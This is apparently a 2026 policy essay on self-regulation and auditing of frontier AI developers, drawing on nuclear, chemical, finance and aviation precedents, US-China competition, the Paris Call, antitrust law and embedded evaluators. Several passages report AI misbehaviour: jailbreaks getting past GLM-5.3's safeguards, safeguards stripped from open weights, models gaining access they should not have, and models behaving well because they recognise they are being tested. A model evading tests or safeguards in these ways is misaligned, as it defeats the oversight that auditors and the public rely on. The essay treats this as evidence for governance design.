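| | Nuclear (INPO) | Chemicals (Responsible Care before 2005) | Stockbroking (FINRA) | Aircraft (FAA and Boeing) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **How many firms** | 45 operators in 1995, 25 by 2012 | About 180 | More than 3,300 | A few large manufacturers |
| **Who inspects** | INPO's staff and people from other plants | Each company grades itself | FINRA's examiners | The FAA, with manufacturers' employees |
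| **Strongest penalty** | Losing insurance, or a report to a regulator that can close the plant | Expulsion, never used | A ban from the business | No approval, or grounding |
| **Does one firm's failure hurt the others?** | Yes, it could close every plant | Yes, especially after Bhopal | Somewhat, though people still need brokers | Less, since airlines can buy from a rival |
| **Results** | Fewer unplanned shutdowns, with several possible causes | No faster fall in pollution, but probably fewer accidents | No clear measure of investors' losses | Very few crashes, but two that better checks might have prevented |

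A shared reputation gives companies a reason to set up a programme, but they can also protect that reputation through public relations. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation probably needs penalties from "informed outsiders", who understand the business but don't belong to it. King later listed similar conditions in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*: pressure from the government or campaigners, impartial checks, and a forum where members can revise the rules.

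After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a presidential commission considered recommending a body like INPO for offshore drilling. Claims Journal (2010) reported that the commission's co-chairman, Bill Reilly, wanted any such body to supplement strong federal regulation. Ellis doubted that other industries could copy INPO. He subtitled a 2015 talk about it "Why Does It Work And Why Can't It Be Replicated?"

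### Where AI has the right conditions

There are only about a dozen frontier AI developers. Thomas argues that a supervisor could watch so few companies closely, whereas Madoff could hide among thousands of brokers. But having so few companies also makes discipline harder. If five companies funded a standards body equally, it would lose a fifth of its income by expelling one, whereas FINRA would lose about 0.03% by expelling one member if all its members paid the same.

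OpenAI's caution after the June freeze on Anthropic's models showed that AI companies share a reputation to some extent. But a company known for its caution might gain customers from a rival's accident, which no nuclear company could expect after Three Mile Island. Taylor and Wolak also point out that countries can get electricity from sources other than nuclear power, while most people think the economy can't do without finance. Governments increasingly treat AI as essential too, so its developers may expect, as banks do, that the public will be angry after a disaster but won't shut them down.

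The American government has shown that it will step in, but it is poorly prepared to judge which companies to punish. When Taylor and Wolak wrote, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had about 4,000 employees and a $1 billion budget, and it ran its own inspections. CAISI has far fewer resources. The threat of government punishment makes companies more careful only if they believe that careful companies will escape it. The June freeze gave them little reason to believe this because it followed no published criteria.

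AI also lacks the insurance that helped keep members in INPO. AI companies can operate without catastrophe cover, and insurers couldn't provide enough of it anyway. Thomas notes that private nuclear insurers offer policies of only $500 million, less than the cover on a single airliner. The penalty for leaving an AI standards body would therefore have to come from elsewhere, most obviously a law making membership compulsory.

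### Where the comparison breaks down

INPO's inspections depend on engineers visiting other companies' nuclear plants. Power companies could allow this because they mostly sold electricity in different regions at regulated prices, so they lost little by sharing what they knew. An OpenAI engineer who spent two weeks inspecting Anthropic could come back with training methods worth billions of dollars, so AI inspectors will probably have to come from outside the industry. That protects secrets but gives up much of INPO's advantage, which was that its inspectors knew how to run a reactor.

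Cooperation among rivals also raises legal problems. In *Self-Regulation and Antitrust*, Pitofsky warned that companies can use self-regulation, often out of public sight, to damage competitors they fear they can't beat in the market. He still thought antitrust law should leave room for honest safety programmes. AI companies could safely share reports of failed safeguards, but a joint decision on release dates would need much closer supervision.

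INPO's inspectors were blunter when only the plant's owner would read their reports, so AI inspectors might be less candid if they had to publish everything. But if the reports are secret, the public has to trust the inspectors. One compromise, suggested by Nguyen and colleagues, is to publish a rating and keep the findings confidential. Companies might still press the inspector to soften a failing grade, so the regulator would need to read the full report.

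AI doesn't yet have the accident record that other industries used to find out whether their standards worked. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's lower estimate was that a common standard prevented 0.66 accidents a year for every 100 plants. At that rate, a standard covering 12 AI companies, each counted as one plant, would prevent about 0.8 accidents over ten years, far too few to detect. A standard that covered every developer would also leave no non-members for comparison.

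Smaller failures happen more often and would be easier to count. The nuclear industry tracks automatic shutdowns, most of which harm nobody, and AI companies could track successful jailbreaks, filters that stop running, and models that gain access to systems they shouldn't. King and Lenox's study was possible only because the law made every factory report the same chemicals in the same way. California's anonymous summaries of AI incidents won't allow such a study. Even a good count might reveal little about the worst dangers, since a company could have very few jailbreaks and still release a model that helps someone start an epidemic.

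AI products also change much faster. A reactor is mostly the same machine when INPO's team returns two years later, whereas Anthropic released new models in both September and November 2026. An inspector would therefore have to examine how a company tests and changes its models, and someone would have to be there between formal reviews. Changes need particular attention. Boeing made MCAS more powerful late in development, and key FAA officials didn't learn of the change. Google's dispute over its Deep Think update was about whether the change needed a new safety review.

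## Who would be bound, and how compliance would be checked

A standard can hurt the firms that obey it if a serious rival doesn't have to. In the two-firm example, a careful firm whose rival cuts corners expects to earn only 18. Chinese developers are the rivals most likely to escape an American standard. Companies anywhere can decline to sign a voluntary standard, and people can keep using an open-weight model whatever its developer later promises. Even a standard that bound every company would change little if violations went unnoticed.

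### The lead over China

Sacks warns that an approval agency would handicap the United States against China, and his warning applies to any rule that binds only domestic firms. Some supporters of regulation, including Amodei, share part of this worry. Amodei opposes a pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

The drawbacks of such a rule depend on how far ahead American companies are. Most Chinese developers publish their models' weights (Luong 2026, *Two Loops*), so the gap between open-weight and closed models is a rough guide to the gap between the two countries. The research group Epoch AI estimated in May that the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January. The lag is longer for cyberattack ability, at six to seven months, based on GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu (Barry,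 *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

The estimated gap depends heavily on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compares models on 17 benchmarks and puts the gap at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not, so the larger figure may be closer to the truth. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the US-China performance gap at about 3%, but a difference in scores doesn't show how long it would take to close. That gap may soon grow. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, reported that chip controls and a crackdown on distillation (training one model on another's answers) could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

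A lead of four to nine months is long enough for most of the duties in current proposals, since writing a risk report or admitting an auditor takes staff time but needn't delay a model by months. A limit on speed could use up the lead. If Amodei's proposed wait delayed each new generation by 90 days while Chinese developers kept up their pace, a four-month lead would shrink to one month after a single generation, and a nine-month lead would be gone after three.

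Chinese developers might not keep up their pace, however. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party concluded in November that much of China's apparent progress relies on capabilities extracted from American models, partly through fraudulent accounts. Developers who learn from the leaders' models would have less to learn from if the leaders slowed down. Chinese developers also have much less computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese companies Zhipu and MiniMax combined. A standard that required better security could even lengthen the American lead by making models harder to steal or copy.

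### How long domestic safeguards protect anyone

The same gap determines how long a safeguard on American models keeps a dangerous ability away from attackers. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, it gave access only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that five months later, GLM-5.3 had a similar ability to build complete cyberattacks, and anyone could download it.

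In simulated tests that Fasano and colleagues published for Anthropic, a competitor of GLM-5.3's developer Zhipu, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but never got past Claude's. CAISI independently called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far, which supports the finding about its abilities but not the comparison of safeguards.

Anthropic's restraint therefore gained about five months. That delay helps in computer security, because defenders can fix flaws before attackers find them. It helps much less in biology, where five months is rarely enough to develop a vaccine and give it to a whole population. So a standard that does not cover foreign open-weight models is a bigger problem for biological risk than for cyberattack.

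The House committees say that someone with a model's weights can remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing, so better filters can't solve this. A standard for open-weight models would therefore have to require testing them with the safeguards removed, before the weights are published.

### Market access and talks

A government can bar foreign developers from selling to its citizens unless they meet the domestic standard, as Hassabis proposes. This would put some pressure on Chinese companies. The House committees found that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely because they are cheap and easy to customise. The committees sought documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They also found that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. A developer that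 hopes to earn money from American companies would lose more from a ban than one that gives its models away.

Enforcing such a ban would be difficult, because a company can adapt a downloaded model, rename it and build it into another product. The ban also wouldn't stop criminals. In late September and early October, someone breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports cited by the committees, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. Control over market access gives governments power over companies that want customers, but not over an attacker who has already downloaded a model.

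Only the Chinese government can directly require Chinese developers to test models before publishing them. Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls. The two governments have taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which could help in an emergency but wouldn't oblige any developer to test or withhold a model. China may restrict some models for its own reasons. The committees mention reports that Beijing has considered limiting overseas access to the most advanced ones. That would help with misuse abroad, but outsiders would know less about what Chinese developers have built.

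### Who signed the Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron hosted governments and AI companies for a declaration on AI safety. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six governments and ten companies. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but left out the Japanese company Sakana AI.

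| | On both lists | On one list only |
|---|---|---|
| **Governments** | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway | Japan, Sierra Leone, United Kingdom |
| **Companies** | OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere, Hugging Face, Synthesia, Domyn, Black Forest Labs | Sakana AI |

According to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the call, although the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. No Chinese company appears on either list.

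The signatories agreed to work towards a common framework for testing models and managing their risks, and to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format. Developers promised to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which lets each of them argue that a particular test is inappropriate or disproportionate. They also promised to be able to shut down models "within their control", which excludes weights other people have downloaded. Stanciuc reports that the declaration sets no shared limits on risk, and that the French safety group CeSIA said it lacked teeth. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch version list verification among the urgent priorities, but the Canadian version doesn't.

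Of the six companies that signed the White House accord, only Anthropic and OpenAI also signed the Paris Call. But refusing one pledge doesn't prove that a company is careless. In December, Google and Nvidia joined Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft in signing the Dumfries House Principles, a set of ten brokered by Britain (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*). A company that can choose among several pledges can pick the least demanding one, so pledges are no substitute for a law that applies whether or not a developer signs.

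### When an agreement looks like a cartel

Developers could try to ease the race themselves by agreeing to wait for each other, but that might be illegal in the United States. Felstead (2026) explains in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that the Sherman Act bans agreements "in restraint of trade", and that courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as fixing prices, as illegal without examining the reasons for them. Courts judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

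A joint pause resembles an agreement to restrict output, the kind of agreement that courts condemn most readily. If all the bakers in a town agreed to bake less bread, they could charge more for it. AI companies that agreed to release nothing new before March would also limit what customers could buy, and their existing models would face less competition. Felstead discusses a scheme in which a developer whose model failed a safety test would tell its rivals, and all of them would pause until they had adequate protections. Felstead writes that this might be the most useful safety measure available, but that a court could easily see it as a restriction on output.

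Good intentions may not be much of a defence in an antitrust case. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that competition would lead to cheap, unsafe buildings, but the Court held that the rule of reason doesn't allow the defence that competition itself is harmful. AI companies that defended a joint pause by blaming competition for unsafe models would be making a very similar argument.

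Courts are more lenient towards technical standards, which can help customers compare products. They usually judge standards under the rule of reason, but become suspicious when some firms use one to exclude a rival. In 1988 the Supreme Court let a verdict stand against a maker of steel electrical conduit that had helped pack a standards meeting with new members to vote down plastic conduit. Developers of closed models would take a similar risk if they wrote a standard to exclude open-weight models.

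*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists ways for developers to cooperate, from exchanging methods to pausing together. The legal risk varies roughly as follows.

| What rivals agree to do | Does it limit what they sell? | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Share safety methods and warn each other about incidents | No | Low |
| Test each other's unreleased models | No, but each learns what the others plan to sell | Moderate |
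| Write a minimum standard for testing | It can, if some rivals can't meet it | Moderate, and lower if outsiders take part |
| Hold back models together | Yes | High |

The federal government is unlikely to sue over the first kind of cooperation. It negotiated the White House accord itself, and it communicates with the companies through the Frontier Model Forum, whose members have already agreed to share safety information. A joint delay is much more likely to lead to a lawsuit, because customers and competitors can also sue, for three times their losses, and a friendly administration couldn't protect the companies from those suits.

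Fear of a legal case can also stop companies from cooperating in ways that courts would probably allow. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only models that were already public. Felstead suggests that worry about regulators may have been the reason.

Felstead proposes three kinds of remedy. The simplest is official guidance. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and could issue new ones that cover AI safety. Andrew Ferguson, who voted against the withdrawal, is now a vice chair of the White House task force, so the idea may have at least one supporter there. Companies could also ask the Justice Department for a review letter before they begin a project. Guidance and letters would reassure companies about enforcement by the officials who issued them, but private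 plaintiffs could still sue.

The third remedy is an exemption passed by Congress. Felstead would model the exemption for sharing information on a 2015 law that exempts exchanges about cybersecurity threats. Agreements on release need more than existing law offers, because the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which protects joint research, excludes restrictions on output. Felstead would allow such restrictions only in response to specific dangers, for a limited time and subject to review.

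A law imposing the delay would be safer still, because each company would be obeying the government rather than an agreement with its rivals. American companies can generally lobby together for such a law without breaking antitrust rules. Congress can also impose the delay on a developer that disagrees, which a group of companies cannot do.

### What an auditor would examine

An outside auditor can inspect every developer without the developers having to make agreements with each other. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed plan for this. Its 48 contributors include Bengio and Ball, as well as employees of METR and Apollo Research, which could get more business if companies adopted the plan.

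The audits would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended AI behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. For each, an auditor would check whether the company's claims were true, then judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. Auditors would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally and how it makes safety decisions.

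Checking compliance requires access to a company's staff, the inner workings of its models, its training records, information on how it allocates computing power, and minutes and other governance records. To protect secrets, a company could show its most sensitive material to a few auditors on its own premises, under a strict non-disclosure agreement.

Access to a company's logs can matter more than sophisticated tests. Suppose the contractors' conversations that Anthropic failed to filter made up 1% of all conversations. An auditor who checked 500 randomly chosen logs to see whether the filters had run would have had a 99% chance of finding at least one unfiltered conversation. Testing the public version of the model would never have revealed the problem.

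Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance to indicate how much an audit proves. The first matches the best current practice and relies heavily on information from the company. The second, which they recommend as a near-term goal for leading developers, gives auditors more private information and requires them to take less on trust. The fourth would let auditors rule out any serious deception by the company, but neither the third nor the fourth is technically feasible yet. Auditors in 2027 could therefore catch carelessness and many broken promises, but they might miss a company determined to cheat.

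Audits also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the assumptions behind each conclusion, and the conclusion to lapse when those assumptions no longer hold. They would combine periodic reviews of things that change slowly, such as governance, with automatic monitoring and a new review after any major release or incident. Under that rule, Google's Deep Think update could have triggered a review even if Google believed the previous one covered it.

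### Who chooses the auditor, and who pays

The six companies that signed the White House accord later agreed to hire auditors by 31 December, and Illinois will require an annual audit from 2028. In both cases, the company chooses and pays its own auditor. An auditor that criticises a client too harshly may lose that business, and it would struggle to replace the income because there are so few developers to work for.

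Finance shows how serious this can become. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work there. Enron collapsed the following year after hiding enormous debts. Congress responded by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects auditors and can punish them. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI, which would need government approval for its standards and could revoke an auditor's accreditation. They would also standardise auditors' terms so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, require auditors to disclose financial ties, and make people wait before moving between jobs at an auditor and a developer.

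These rules would reduce the conflict of interest but not remove it. A simple further step would be for the oversight body to assign auditors and bill the developer. Auditors would then no longer need to please the company to keep the work.

Anthropic says its evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company, but evaluators can have other conflicts of interest. Anthropic has partnered with Accenture on evaluation, and says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in it over five years. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so a report that frightened customers away could hurt the rest of its business. METR, a non-profit, doesn't have that particular conflict.

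### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Six METR employees work at Anthropic, with company equipment, desks and access to internal tools. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that they can publish their conclusions without a company veto. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Both reports can be true if Anthropic removes only details that would help attackers or competitors. METR should at least be free to disclose when a redaction weakens the evidence for its conclusion.

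Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why it isn't enough to test a finished model shortly before release. The attack on Hugging Face came from models still in development, so a test of the final version would have been too late. Many risks also depend as much on how the company works as on the model, for instance on whether its monitoring covers every internal use. And a model may behave well because it recognises that it is being tested.

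Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to confirm or disprove a developer's specific safety claims. If a company claimed to monitor every model it used internally, evaluators would look for one it didn't monitor. Apollo warns that the arrangement may achieve little if evaluators lack access or staff, or if their findings have little effect on decisions. Anthropic's leaders still decide whether to release a model, so METR's influence there comes mainly from what it can publish.

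Giving outsiders this much access also creates a security risk. METR disclosed in August that it had two notable security incidents this year. In one, attackers stole a key that worked only for public AI models. But METR now has people inside Anthropic and an agreement with OpenAI, which makes it a much more attractive target. A standard that requires deep access should therefore set security rules for auditors as well as developers.

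### Too few auditors

Nobody can say exactly how many qualified auditors exist, because the field has no established qualification. Anthropic and OpenAI have together named about half a dozen organisations as evaluators, and METR works with both companies. Some evaluators are specialists, such as SecureBio, which works on biological risk. That is only part of what Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover. They suggest that small organisations could form consortia, and that the field should set up an accreditation programme with different certificates for different specialities.

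If each of the dozen or so frontier developers had a team the size of METR's at Anthropic, the industry would need about 72 full-time evaluators. Even this modest number could be hard to hire, because auditors, like CAISI, would have to compete with the developers for scarce experts. All six signatories of the accord have to find an auditor within the same few weeks. Some may meet the deadline by hiring a large consulting firm that has plenty of staff but little experience with frontier models, and the audit might then produce little more than a completed checklist.

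A legislature could phase in audits to match the supply of auditors. Full audits could begin with the handful of developers whose models are most capable. Other developers could have narrower checks that less specialised auditors can carry out, such as whether filters are running and whether the company tested its models when it said it would.
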